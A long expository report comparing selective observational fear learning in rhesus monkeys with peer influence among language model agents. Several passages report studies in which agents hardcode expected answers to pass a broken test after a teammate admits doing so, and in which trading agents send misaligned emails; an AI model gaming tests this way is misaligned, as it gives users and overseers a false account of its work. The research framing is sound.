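# Selective observational learning in monkeys and in language model agents

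## What it means to learn selectively from others

Selective observational learning is learning some, but not all, of what others show through their behaviour. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) found that laboratory-reared monkeys came to fear toy snakes after watching videotapes of other monkeys reacting to them in terror. A separate group watched the same reactions on tapes edited to replace the snakes with artificial flowers, and did not come to fear flowers.

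Language models are programs that produce text in response to text, and agents are language models that also act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Agents read one another's messages as they work, and developers train new models on text that other models wrote. This raises a similar question for agents. If one agent reads that another cheated on a test or lied to a user, does it become more likely to do the same, and does the effect depend on which behavior it read about?

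### Learning from an event and learning from a reaction

In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov made famous with his dogs, a neutral stimulus takes on meaning because it regularly occurs with something that matters. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, a textbook module, uses the alarm clock as an example. Waking early makes most people grumpy without any training, so it is the unconditioned stimulus. The alarm's tone means nothing at first, but after enough mornings it brings on the bad mood by itself, at any hour, and has become a conditioned stimulus. Laboratories often use a shock as the unconditioned stimulus. A rat that hears a tone just before a mild shock to its feet will fear the tone after one or two pairings.

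In observational conditioning, one animal (the observer) learns to fear something by watching another (the demonstrator) react to it with fear. *Social Learning in Animals* (Heyes, 1994) set out the standard account. The demonstrator's reaction triggers a matching reaction in the observer, who experiences it together with whatever the demonstrator is looking at. Later, the observer reacts to that thing in the same way even when the demonstrator is gone. In ordinary fear conditioning, an animal learns to fear a tone that is paired with a shock. For the monkeys, the snake took the place of the tone, and another monkey's fear took the place of the shock.

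This procedure also works with people. In *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans*, 43 participants watched a video of a demonstrator who was shown a series of blue and yellow squares. One colour appeared 24 times, and half of those times the demonstrator received a shock to the wrist, twisted the arm and winced. The experimenters then showed the participants the squares with no demonstrator and no shocks, immediately afterwards and again 72 hours later. Since the participants never felt a shock, any fear of that colour had to come from watching the demonstrator.

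Psychologists disagree about whether the observer has to feel anything for observational conditioning to work. Monkeys that showed more fear while watching also showed more fear later, but Heyes pointed out that the earlier fear could be a result of the learning and not its cause. Giving observers an anti-anxiety drug before the demonstration would be one way to test this. Heyes preferred a much broader definition, which covers any later change in behaviour that comes from seeing, through a demonstrator, how two events are related. Olsson, Pärnamets and colleagues (2019) put more weight on social processes in *Social learning of threat and safety*. According to their review, the mechanisms overlap only partly with those of direct conditioning, and the outcome depends on how the learner processes social information, including through empathy. Heyes's definition requires only that the learner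 pick up a relation between events, so it doesn't rule out language models. But if the effect depends on empathy, monkeys and agents could show similar results for quite different reasons.

Most psychologists, including Cook and Mineka, call the watched animal the "model", which is ambiguous when the learner is a language model. This report follows Heyes in using "demonstrator" and "observer", and uses "model" only for language models. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026) also uses "demonstrator".

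### Two routes into a language model

A language model runs on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which developers set by training. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) describes how new data can be placed in either the context or the weights. The context is the text a model has available when it answers. Data placed there leaves the weights unchanged, and the model processes the text afresh each time. Developers can instead write the data into the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Data in the context stops having an effect once it is removed, whereas a change to the weights persists from one conversation to the next. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the context to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

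A shared team chat is a simple case of learning through context. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams of three with a scripted fourth member. Each agent had to write a short function that passed five tests, but the fifth test contradicted the written instructions, so honest code could not pass it. One task, for example, asked for a function that identifies leap years, and the last test required 1900 to count as one, although it was not. After every agent had run its tests, the fourth member either admitted that it had written the expected answer into its code, reported that it had left the bad test failing and explained why, or said nothing. Across 420 teams and seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated when the fourth member was silent, 66.2% after the admission and 55.7% after the honest report. No weights changed, so the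 same model in a new session without the chat would not be influenced by what its teammate wrote.

That makes it a little awkward to call the effect learning. Heyes discussed rats that prefer food bearing another rat's scent, and noted that researchers would not conventionally count this as learning if the preference lasts only as long as the scent is there. A teammate's message in an agent's context is much like that scent. Computer scientists use the term "in-context learning", which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes this kind of change for a lasting one.

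The usual case of learning through weights is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher". According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), training on the long written reasoning of strong models has become the main way to pass that reasoning on to small ones. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), one of the teachers has 397 billion weights and the smallest student has 0.8 billion. The student learns to predict, piece by piece, the teacher's reasoning and answer to each question. In one variant, the researchers train the student on the answers alone. After training, the student works without seeing the teacher's text.

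The routes also differ in who chooses what the learner learns from. Ozer and colleagues' agents had to call a tool to open the chat, and some never did. In distillation, the developers pick the student's examples and decide how heavily each one counts. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers whose makers had altered their outputs to make them harder to imitate, and found that giving extra weight to the most useful examples raised the students' accuracy by roughly 50% over training on all examples equally. Such a student has learned selectively in a sense, but because the training procedure selected the examples, the result is not evidence that the student itself tends to learn selectively.

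A model may not have the same leanings when it learns in context as when it is fine-tuned, so a finding about one method may not apply to the other. Ghosh and colleagues taught artificial languages to 18 open models both ways. The two methods produced similar preferences while the models had only partly learned a language, but the preferences diverged as the models improved. Performance also varied much more between models in context than after fine-tuning. Learning strings from an invented grammar is very different from learning from a colleague's bad example, so this is only a hint, but it is reason enough to test each method separately.

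### A disposition is more than an act

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations. An agent might write in the answer to one broken test after a teammate had done so. An agent with a disposition to cheat would also game other tasks in other settings, even when no teammate had done so first.

Much of what looks like contagion between agents does not meet this standard. Li and Acquisti (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that traded with one another by email on behalf of different parties. Some of the emails were misaligned, meaning roughly that they involved conduct the people behind the agents had not asked for and would not endorse. Receiving a misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65. But running low on stock multiplied the odds by almost as much, 1.58, even though low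 stock gives an agent no behavior to copy. A sharp reply to a sharp email can likewise be a reaction to the immediate situation that reflects no lasting tendency. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents take on antisocial traits after playing competitive games, which is closer to a change in disposition.

An observer can also learn from others without copying them. Heyes describes an experiment in which a rhesus monkey watched another monkey lift one of two objects to look for food. When there was food underneath, the observer tended to choose the same object, and when there was none, it tended to choose the other. The observer learned from the demonstrator in both cases, but a researcher who counts only matching choices will miss the learning in the second.

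An agent that cheats because its user told it to is following an instruction, which doesn't show that it learned anything from a peer. The scripted teammate in Ozer and colleagues' experiment gave no orders and only reported what it had done. Even so, obedience and learning from a peer can be hard to tell apart in practice. After reading the teammate's admission, one agent reasoned that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites" ("hardcoding" is writing the expected answer straight into the code). The agent seems to have treated the admission as information about what the team allowed. It might well behave differently in a team with other habits, whereas one would not expect a disposition to cheat to depend on the team in this way.

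*Learning via instructions about observations* (Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer, 2022) tested whether reading about a demonstrator has the same effect as watching one. Psychologists often use "instruction" for any verbal information about events, not only commands. In two of the experiments, people either saw a man taste two cookies, liking one and disliking the other, or only read that he would. In the other two, the demonstrator showed distress. Reading alone changed people's reactions, but the results were mixed on whether it worked as well as watching. An agent in a team chat also has only a description to go on, written by the teammate it is learning from, so Kasran and colleagues' readers are a closer comparison for the chat experiment than the monkeys that watched a video screen.

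### Four reasons why learning can look selective

Observers may take up one behaviour and ignore another because of what the demonstrator shows, who the demonstrator is, who the observer is, or how noticeable the cue was. Only the first of these is a content-specific constraint, a limit on learning that depends on what the demonstrator shows, not on how often or how clearly. For example, rats and people readily connect an illness with a flavour, but much less readily with a light or a tone. Psychologists call the evolutionary explanation of such cases preparedness.

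Observers can appear selective about what they learn when they are only responding to differences between demonstrators. People tend to learn from those of higher status, such as parents and teachers, as the Noba module notes. Cook and Mineka knew from earlier work that the strength of a demonstrator monkey's fear closely predicted how much fear the observer acquired. A demonstrator that was terrified of snakes and only uneasy around flowers would have created the whole difference in what observers learned, so they used identical footage of the demonstrator for both. Research on agents does not always separate the effects of the demonstrator from those of the content. In the study of competitive games, malicious opponents strengthened the antisocial traits, but these opponents differed from others in both character and behavior, so the result cannot be attributed to either one. The choice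 of demonstrator also matters in distillation, where small students do not always gain most from the strongest teacher.

Observers also differ, and agents differ enormously. In the team chat, two Claude models never cheated under any condition, although more than 90% of those agents opened the message when there was one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most easily swayed. Of its agents, 78.3% cheated beside a silent teammate, 98.3% after the admission and 45.0% after the honest report. The honest report lowered the rate by 33 percentage points and the admission raised it by 20, but this difference may come entirely from the starting rate. A model that already cheats 78% of the time has only 22 points left to rise and 78 to fall, so these results don't establish that honesty spreads more easily than cheating.

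Conditioning is stronger with salient, or easily noticed, cues. Cook and Mineka's flowers were brightly coloured and their toy snakes rather dull, at least to the human eye, so salience would seem to favour conditioning to the flowers. Agents can miss a cue entirely. In a pilot run of the team chat, 36 agents received notice of a new message only after they had chosen to submit their work, and none opened it. Judged only by their cheating rates, those agents could have seemed immune to peer influence. When the researchers moved the notice earlier, the Claude agents read the message and still did not cheat, which is much better evidence that they resisted peer influence. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents still never opened the message. Most of them had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate posted anything, and they submitted as soon as their tests passed.

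To find a content-specific constraint, a researcher has to vary only the behaviour being demonstrated and keep the demonstrator, the observer and the prominence of the message the same. Even that is not quite enough, because monkeys might fail to learn a fear of flowers if they learn poorly about flowers in general. Psychologists therefore look for a selective association, a pairing that is easier to learn than others when neither the cue nor the outcome alone explains the difference. The equivalent for agents would be a behaviour that a model does not pick up from a peer, even though it picks up other behaviours from that peer and can learn this one in some other way.

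## How monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers

### Fear that depended on upbringing

In 1980 Mineka, Keir and Price compared ten rhesus monkeys raised in the wild with ten raised in a laboratory to find out why some fear snakes and others don't. They put food on the far side of a real snake, a toy snake or some other snake-like object, and watched whether the monkey would reach past it. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of the real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted very mildly, according to the abstract reprinted in *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits.

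The fear was hard to remove. The same researchers gave eight wild-reared monkeys seven sessions of flooding, in which an animal is kept near the thing it fears until the fear dies down. Over the sessions, the monkeys began to reach past the snake for food sooner. Their signs of distress faded within each session but did not decline from one session to the next, and only three of the eight showed a substantial and lasting change. A monkey can apparently learn to reach past a snake while it is still afraid. Timing the reach alone would therefore have made the treatment look more successful than it was, and the later experiments recorded both reaching time and signs of distress.

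Many wild primates fear snakes. Öhman and Mineka (2003), in *The Malicious Serpent*, cite a review of field reports covering 11 genera of primates. In virtually every recorded encounter with a large snake, the primates gave alarm calls, kept away or mobbed it. The same review found no consistent fear among captive primates, which suggested that monkeys learn the fear in the wild. The wild-reared monkeys that Mineka and her colleagues studied came from India, which has cobras and many other poisonous snakes, so they were unlikely to have learned from being bitten, because few would have survived. The researchers suspected that young monkeys learn the fear by watching other monkeys.

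Mineka et al. tested in 1984 whether monkeys learn to fear snakes from other monkeys. Vaninetti (2023), in *Mineka et al. (1984) Critique*, a student's review of the study, describes two experiments. The first showed that young monkeys raised in family groups in the laboratory had not acquired their elders' fear of snakes, presumably because no snake had ever appeared for the elders to react to. In the second, six laboratory-reared monkeys watched five wild-reared monkeys with snakes, over six sessions of 15 trials each. The observers soon became afraid of snakes and were still afraid three months later.

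Cook and Mineka later wrote that "most" of the observers in these first experiments acquired an intense fear. In 1985, they and two colleagues published a similar study showing that observers could also acquire the fear from demonstrators they were not related to and did not know.

### How a demonstrator's fear does its work

In 1993 Mineka and Cook published three experiments on the mechanism. If the demonstrator's fear acts like the shock in ordinary conditioning, it should upset an observer that has learned nothing yet, and a stronger display should upset it more. In the first experiment, the more fear the demonstrators showed with snakes, the more fear the observers showed while watching, which supported the second prediction.

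In the second experiment, all the observers watched frightened demonstrator monkeys, but only some of the observers could see the snake that the demonstrators feared. Every observer became distressed in the first session, but only those that could see the snake continued to show fear in later sessions. The others had habituated, meaning that their response faded as they got used to seeing a frightened monkey.

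By the second session, an observer that could see the snake was probably reacting to the snake itself rather than to the frightened demonstrator. The third experiment suggests this because observers acquired a significant fear of snakes in a single session, and the fear reached full strength after about eight minutes of watching a frightened demonstrator.

Heyes questioned whether an observer's fear while watching is a cause of the learning or a result of it. In the later sessions it was probably a result. But in the first session, even the observers with no snake in view were distressed, and they can't have been reacting to anything they had learned about snakes. Another monkey's fear is upsetting in itself, at least for a while. We still don't know whether an observer has to be upset to learn, because none of the three experiments prevented the distress and then tested for learning.

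Earlier observation can also keep a monkey from learning the fear. In 1986 the same two researchers let one group of monkeys watch calm monkeys with snakes before they watched frightened ones. *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling* (Askew, Reynolds and colleagues, 2015) reports that six of the eight monkeys in this group did not acquire the fear. The two researchers called this effect immunisation. Another group, which had spent time with snakes beforehand but without a demonstrator, did learn the fear. The researchers were less sure of this result because, with so few animals, they could have missed a modest protective effect.

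Later work with children gives some reason to share their doubt. Askew and colleagues showed 105 children, aged seven to ten, pictures of an unfamiliar Australian marsupial next to photographs of frightened faces. Children with no preparation came to fear the animal and wanted to keep away from it. Children who had first seen it alone or beside happy faces did not, so familiarity alone protected the children, although it had not protected the monkeys. In a separate experiment, 56 children read a leaflet first. One leaflet explained that people sometimes fear harmless things and another gave reassuring facts about the animals, but neither changed what the children learned from the frightened faces.

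Immunisation matters for the flower experiment because it offers a simple explanation of why hardly anyone fears flowers. Wild monkeys, like most people, have spent their lives around flowers and companions who are calm near them, and this history alone might keep them from learning fear from a frightened demonstrator. Cook and Mineka's observers had spent their whole lives in the laboratory and had no experience of snakes or flowers, so immunisation could not explain why they learned to fear one and not the other.

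### One performance, two objects

To compare the two objects fairly, Cook and Mineka needed demonstrators that were equally afraid of both. They had no monkeys that were afraid of flowers, so they used videotape. They first tested whether monkeys could learn from a screen by showing observers tapes of monkeys reacting to snakes. The observers learned to fear snakes from the tapes without first being trained to watch television.

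For the tapes, the researchers filmed two demonstrators reacting fearfully to a live snake and a very large toy snake. One was a 32-year-old female that had lived in the wild in India for about five years. The other was a seven-year-old female from the laboratory that had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey in the 1986 experiments.

The researchers edited the tapes to replace the original snake with either a smaller toy snake or a pair of silk flowers. The snake and flower tapes therefore showed the same frightened monkey making the same movements for the same length of time. The toy snakes and the flowers were about the same size on the screen, roughly 17 to 20 centimetres long. Neither moved, so the observers' fear of the snakes could not have been just a response to movement.

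The researchers did both the filming and the testing in a Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, a cage that faces an open plastic box with a ledge along its far wall. An experimenter behind a one-way mirror puts an object in the box and a treat on the ledge, then raises a blind. The monkey has to reach over the object to get the treat, and the frightened demonstrator on the tapes never does. For training, the researchers put a television in the apparatus about a metre from the cage.

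Experiment 1 had 22 observers aged four to 11, 19 of them female. They practised with wooden blocks in the box until they took the treat within ten seconds on 18 of 20 consecutive trials. They were then tested in 14 one-minute trials. In six of these, the box held toy snakes for the snake group or silk flowers for the flower group, and in the other eight it held blocks for both groups. The observers then had 12 training sessions over three or four weeks, after which the researchers repeated the test.

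In each session an observer watched one tape of each demonstrator. A tape lasted a little over eight minutes and contained six one-minute trials of fear. It also contained 14 trials of about five seconds each, placed before, between and after the fear trials, in which the demonstrator reached straight over a block and took its treat. An observer therefore saw 12 minutes of fear per session and nearly two and a half hours over the whole course, far more than observers had needed with live demonstrations.

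The researchers measured how long the observer took to reach for the treat, and recorded 60 seconds if it never did. They also looked for 12 signs of disturbance, including retreating to the back of the cage, clutching or shaking the bars, grimacing, lip-smacking, staring, looking away and raised fur. They divided each minute into three parts and counted each sign at most once per part, so the highest possible score for a trial was 36. Real scores were far lower, because a monkey cannot stare at something and look away from it at once, and each frightened animal tended to show its own few signs. When two people scored the same sessions, they agreed on 36 of the 42 behaviours they recorded.

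Before training, both groups reached for the treat quickly and showed little disturbance. After training, the snake group took significantly longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block and showed significantly more disturbance. The flower group reached over the flowers as readily as before.

The most important statistic here is the three-way interaction, which tests whether the reaction to the snakes or flowers changed more in one group than in the other, beyond any change in the reaction to the blocks. Its size is given as an F value, which compares the difference between conditions with the ordinary variation among animals. With 22 animals in two groups, an F above about 4.35 would occur less than one time in 20 if there were no real difference. Cook and Mineka obtained 6.85 for the delay in reaching and 6.52 for disturbance. These effects are clear but not overwhelming, and the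 agreement between two quite different measures strengthens the evidence.

The test also measured slightly more than recognition, because it included a green snake and a purple and red pair of flowers that had not appeared on the tapes. The scores were averages over all the toy snakes or all the flowers.

During training, the television blocked the experimenter's view of the observer, so nobody could systematically record how the monkeys reacted to the tapes. The researchers did notice monkeys retreating and looking away when the demonstrator was afraid, occasionally reaching for the treat on the screen, and paying less attention in later sessions. But they did not report these reactions separately for each group. Monkeys in the flower group may have watched less closely or found the scene less upsetting, and the final test could not reveal either.

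### Crocodiles and rabbits

Flowers are an odd comparison for snakes because they are plants. Monkeys might be slow to fear any plant, or might learn to fear only things that look like animals. Cook and Mineka therefore ran a second experiment with a toy rabbit as the harmless object and a toy crocodile as the dangerous one. They chose the crocodile partly because of a pilot study in which wild-reared monkeys feared lizards and a toy crocodile about as much as snakes. Laboratory-reared monkeys did not fear the lizards or the crocodile, and neither group feared a toy rabbit.

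The 20 observers, nine males and 11 females, had not seen either toy before. This time each tape showed both toys. One group saw a demonstrator react fearfully to the crocodile and calmly to the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The fearful reactions again came from the footage with snakes. For the calm reactions, the researchers filmed the demonstrators reaching over an empty box and added the toy afterwards. The observers again had 12 sessions, with a test after every fourth one.

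After training, the monkeys that had seen a fearful reaction to the toy crocodile took longer to reach over it, but not over the toy rabbit. The monkeys that had seen a fearful reaction to the rabbit reached over both toys as quickly as before. The three-way interaction was stronger than in the first experiment for the delay in reaching (F = 11.95) and similar for disturbance (F = 7.62).

The results for disturbance are less clear. The crocodile group's increase in disturbance around the crocodile narrowly missed significance, with a p value of .0126 against Cook and Mineka's threshold of .0125. The miss is too small to matter much, particularly since the group was significantly more disturbed by the crocodile than by the rabbit after training. The rabbit group became significantly less disturbed by the rabbit after watching demonstrators that seemed terrified of it, which the researchers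 had not expected and did not explain. The monkeys may have grown used to a strange toy over several tests, but there is no sign here of a weak fear that a larger experiment would have detected.

Showing both toys to both groups also addressed a possible objection to the first experiment. Frightening an animal can make it jumpier in general, an effect called sensitisation, and the effect might be stronger for some things than for others. Any upsetting film might therefore bring out a fear of reptiles, whatever the demonstrator appeared to be looking at. But the rabbit group did not come to fear the crocodile, even though its tapes showed both the crocodile and the same displays of fear, which suggests that the observers had to see the fear and the crocodile together.

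In this experiment, the crocodile group's fear reached its full level by the first test, after four sessions, and did not measurably increase over the next eight. Learning was also fast in the live demonstrations. This makes it less likely that the rabbit group only needed more time, since its fear had not begun to increase after three times as much training as the crocodile group needed.

### The reversed tapes and the food task

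*Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* reported the experiments with tapes that showed both snakes and flowers. It appeared in 1990, but Cook and Mineka had run these experiments before the ones in the 1989 paper. The 1989 paper cites them as "Cook & Mineka, 1989" because the manuscript was still awaiting publication, so the two articles are easy to confuse.

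One group watched tapes of demonstrators that were afraid of toy snakes and calm with flowers. The other group watched tapes with these reactions reversed. Cook and Mineka report that most of the first group learned to fear snakes but not flowers, while few monkeys in the second group showed any sign of fearing flowers.

Two of the 13 monkeys in the second group showed signs of a significant fear of snakes, although the monkey they had watched on tape was terrified of flowers and indifferent to snakes. Cook and Mineka suggested that some of the fear from the flower trials might have become attached to the snakes because the two kinds of trial followed each other closely. Two animals are too few to establish this. If it did happen, it would mean that monkeys can learn to fear snakes from a demonstrator's fear of something else, even when the same tape shows the demonstrator reacting calmly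 to snakes.

This possibility is one reason the 1989 tapes were simpler. If fear of the snakes had kept observers from learning to fear the flowers, observers that never saw a snake should have learned to fear the flowers. The flower group in the 1989 experiment saw only flowers and blocks, and still learned no fear. The longer tapes had not simply confused the monkeys either, because monkeys that watched them learned, if anything, slightly more fear of snakes than monkeys that watched the simpler tapes.

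None of this yet shows a selective association. Monkeys might learn about snakes more easily in general, because they notice them more or tell them apart more easily. A 1987 experiment had the same weakness. Observers saw demonstrators react to a snake and some flowers side by side, with no way of knowing which one caused the reaction. When the observers later met each object alone, they feared the snake and not the flowers. But a more noticeable cue often reduces learning about a less noticeable one, whatever is being learned.

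The psychologist Vincent LoLordo set out what a researcher has to show to rule this out. Write L(cue, outcome) for how well an animal learns to connect a cue with an outcome. For snakes and flowers, the conditions are:

- L(snake, fear) > L(flower, fear)
- L(flower, food) > 0
- L(snake, food) ≤ L(flower, food)

The spliced tapes show that monkeys learn to fear snakes, but not flowers, by watching other monkeys. This association is selective if monkeys can also learn something about flowers, and if they learn about snakes no more easily than about flowers when the outcome is pleasant.

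The last experiment in the 1990 article addressed the second and third conditions. The researchers used the videotaped snakes and flowers from the fear experiments as signals that told a monkey whether food was available. The task had to be complicated because the monkeys had to solve it using exactly those images. They learned to use the flowers, and Cook and Mineka describe the rates of learning as "fairly comparable" for the two objects. Öhman and Mineka later made the stronger claim that snakes and flowers "served equally well" as signals for food. The earlier wording is safer because an experiment of this kind could easily miss a small difference between the two, although such a difference would hardly account for a large fear of snakes and no detectable fear of flowers.

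The food task differed from the fear experiments in both the outcome and how the monkeys learned. They earned the food through their own responses instead of watching another monkey earn it. The task therefore shows that they could see the flowers, tell them apart from other things and remember what they meant, but not that they could learn about flowers from another monkey. A closer comparison would have had observers learn from a demonstrator that something good goes with flowers. No food task used the toy crocodile and the toy rabbit, so for that pair only the first of LoLordo's conditions has direct support.

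### What splicing does and does not control

Splicing rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the demonstrators were more afraid in one condition than in the other. It also keeps the demonstrator, the length of each display and the number of times the observer sees it the same across conditions. Live demonstrators cannot give two identical performances, and even a monkey that feared flowers would show that fear in its own way. The same kind of substitution is easy to make in a written transcript, which makes a matching experiment on language models possible.

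However, the monkeys on the tapes were always reacting to a snake when they showed fear. The editing equalized the amount of fear across conditions, but not how well the fear suited each object. If rhesus monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, observers of the flower tapes saw a snake reaction next to a flower and may have noticed the mismatch. One rival explanation of the result is based on this possible mismatch.

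Cook and Mineka used footage of monkeys reacting to snakes because the live snake and the very large toy reliably produced extreme fear in both demonstrators. The toy crocodile did not, perhaps because it was smaller. Cook and Mineka also noted that snakes and crocodiles produce similar kinds of fear behaviour. That helps to explain why monkeys could learn to fear crocodiles from footage with snakes, but it leaves open whether the same footage was a fair test for rabbits and flowers. Footage of monkeys terrified of something quite unlike a snake would have been useful. If monkeys who watched it still learned to fear snakes but not flowers, a mismatch between the fear behaviour and the flowers could not be the explanation.

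Splicing also does not remove the physical differences between the objects. A toy snake differs from a silk flower in shape, colour and texture, and the experiments do not show which of these features mattered. They used only two dangerous objects and two harmless ones, so any feature that the snake and the crocodile share, and that the flower and the rabbit lack, could explain the result. For example, both of the toys that monkeys learned to fear were long, low and made of rubber. The food task shows only that such a feature did not make snakes easier to learn about in every setting.

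The groups were small, with 22 monkeys in one of the 1989 experiments and 20 in the other. Small experiments can easily miss a weak effect, so this matters more for the absence of fear of flowers and rabbits than for the fear of snakes and crocodiles, which was large enough to detect anyway. Cook and Mineka acknowledged that it is always awkward to conclude that an animal cannot learn something. However, three sets of observers failed to learn from three different kinds of tape, which is stronger evidence than a single failure. This supports the claim that flowers and rabbits are much harder to learn to fear in this way, but does not show that monkeys cannot learn it at all. Every observer also learned from the same two demonstrators, so the results provide little evidence about how much the effect varies between demonstrators.

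The final test in the 1989 experiments came only two to five days after the last session. The researchers had wanted to wait three months, as in their earlier work, but this was impractical. The fear of snakes probably would have lasted that long, since it had after both live and videotaped demonstrations, but no comparable record exists for the fear of crocodiles.

A more serious question is whether the fear extended beyond the place where the monkeys had learned it. The tapes showed a monkey in the Wisconsin apparatus, and the observers both watched the tapes and took the main test in that apparatus. In the first 1989 experiment, the researchers also tested the observers in the Sackett Self-Selection Circus, a device that lets a monkey choose how close to stay to different objects. Some of those results fell just short of statistical significance, which Cook and Mineka reported in a footnote,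 leaving the details to Cook's doctoral dissertation. The earlier studies with live demonstrators had found fear of snakes in both devices, which is good evidence that observational conditioning can produce a fear that carries over to a new setting. The evidence is weaker for the spliced tapes, on which the comparison between snakes and flowers depends.

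## Why snakes and not flowers

Early theories of learning, including Pavlov's, assumed that an animal can connect any cue with any outcome about equally well, as long as the cues are equally easy to notice. The psychologist Martin Seligman called this the equipotentiality premise, and Cook and Mineka's results are hard to reconcile with it. Researchers' explanations differ mainly on whether monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers because of evolution or because of what the monkeys have already learned.

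### Preparedness

Seligman proposed in the early 1970s that evolution has prepared primates to learn some fears more easily than others. An ancestor that needed many encounters with venomous snakes to learn to avoid them would probably not have survived. Evolution could instead have made the fear inborn, but Öhman and Mineka (2001) argue in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that fast learning is often better. Predators vary from place to place and over time, and an animal that avoided every possible predator would needlessly give up a lot of food.

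Seligman predicted that prepared fears would form quickly, often after a single bad experience, and would resist extinction, the fading of a learned response once nothing bad follows the cue. He also predicted that reasoning would do little to weaken them and that they would depend on older parts of the brain. He suggested that prepared associations obey different laws of learning from others, but specialists in animal learning criticised that idea early and have not taken it seriously since the 1970s. His claim that some associations are selective survived.

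As predicted, the monkeys learned to fear snakes quickly, after only a few minutes of watching a frightened demonstrator. The wild-reared monkeys' fear of snakes also persisted after seven sessions of flooding, but this is only suggestive without a similar fear of something harmless for comparison.

Most of the evidence on extinction comes from people. In 1975 Öhman and two colleagues showed participants pictures of snakes or houses, followed by a shock that each participant had set to be uncomfortable but not painful. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. After a single shock, people kept reacting to the snake through ten more showings without a shock. Even five shocks did not produce a lasting reaction to houses. Participants who received the shocks and the pictures separately did not show the effect, so general jumpiness from the shocks does not explain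 it.

In many of the later experiments of this kind, people learned to react to flowers and mushrooms about as fast as to snakes and spiders, but their reactions to snakes and spiders lasted longer once the shocks stopped. Cook and Mineka's observer monkeys, by contrast, never acquired a measurable fear of flowers. The two findings could have the same cause, although how long a fear lasts is a different question from whether it forms.

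The human finding has also proved unreliable. In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, containing 32 experiments, of skin conductance responses to pictures of snakes and spiders. Ten experiments found greater resistance to extinction than for neutral pictures, and 22 did not. The reviewers concluded that preparedness does not explain where phobias come from. However, Del Giudice points out in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that they sorted the experiments by whether the critical test was statistically significant. Small experiments often miss a real effect, so the 22 non-significant results don't show that the effect is absent. If there were no effect, one or two of the 32 experiments should have reached significance by chance. Ten is well above that, though journals' preference for positive results could account for some of the excess. The count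 is about what one would expect from a small effect that many experiments were too weak to detect, so the human evidence gives the monkey result little support.

### A module for fear

Öhman and Mineka built preparedness into a larger theory, in which mammals have an evolved fear module. A module here is a relatively independent system of mind and brain that evolution has shaped to solve a particular problem, in this case surviving sudden danger. They give it four properties:

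- Selectivity: the module responds most readily to things that threatened the species' ancestors, and most easily learns to respond to them.
- Automaticity: such things can set it off before the animal has consciously recognised them.
- Encapsulation: once it is active, conscious thought can do little to stop it.
- A dedicated brain circuit, centred on a structure called the amygdala, which mammals share.

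They compare the argument to a medical diagnosis, in which no single sign is enough but several together make a strong case. The spliced tapes are evidence only of selectivity, so the other properties need separate evidence.

Öhman and Soares tested whether fear responses are automatic by showing people pictures for 30 milliseconds and immediately covering each one with a scrambled picture, so that viewers could only guess what they had seen. People who were afraid of snakes still sweated more when the hidden picture was a snake, and people who were afraid of spiders did so for spiders. A picture can therefore trigger an existing fear even when the person cannot report seeing it. But a later meta-analysis found no convincing evidence that people can acquire a new fear without noticing what predicts the shock.

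People with phobias usually know that their fear is unreasonable, which fits encapsulation. But in later laboratory experiments, telling participants that the shocks were over reduced their conditioned fear of snakes and spiders at least as much as their conditioned fear of guns. The brain circuit is well documented, but it serves fear in general, so it doesn't explain why snakes should have an advantage over flowers. One can accept everything Cook and Mineka found and still doubt that there is a fear module with all four properties.

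### Prior beliefs about danger

Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, explains why fear of snakes is easier to learn than fear of flowers without appealing to evolved associations. Davey argues that people arrive at the laboratory already expecting something bad to follow a snake, and that this "expectancy bias" helps the association form and persist. The strength of the expectation depends on how dangerous the thing seems, how much the person already fears it, and how closely its meaning matches that of the unpleasant event. Culture and personal experience influence all three. Davey allows that evolved predispositions might exist alongside the bias.

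If he is right, a modern danger should work as well as an ancient one. Three conditioning experiments have tested this, with mixed results. In 1981 Hugdahl and Kärker found that responses to snakes and spiders outlasted responses to electrical outlets. In 1986 E. W. Cook (not the Michael Cook of the monkey experiments) and two colleagues found that responses to snakes outlasted responses to guns, even though the unpleasant event was a loud noise, which fits a gun better than a snake.

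Critics of preparedness most often cite the third experiment, by Hugdahl and Johnsen in 1989. Participants saw pictures of snakes or guns, pointing either at the viewer or to one side, followed by a shock or a loud noise. With a shock, conditioning was strongest for snakes facing the viewer, and with a noise, it was strongest for guns facing the viewer. Resistance to extinction did not differ significantly between these two combinations, so the modern threat matched the ancestral one.

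Öhman and Mineka doubt that the participants had learned much about the guns. Pointed guns produced strong reactions before any noise. When the noise followed only the gun that pointed to one side, people still reacted more to the gun that pointed at them. This looks more like sensitisation than a new association. It is a good objection to the claim that people learn about guns as easily as snakes, but it also implies that a fear acquired entirely within a lifetime can closely resemble a prepared one.

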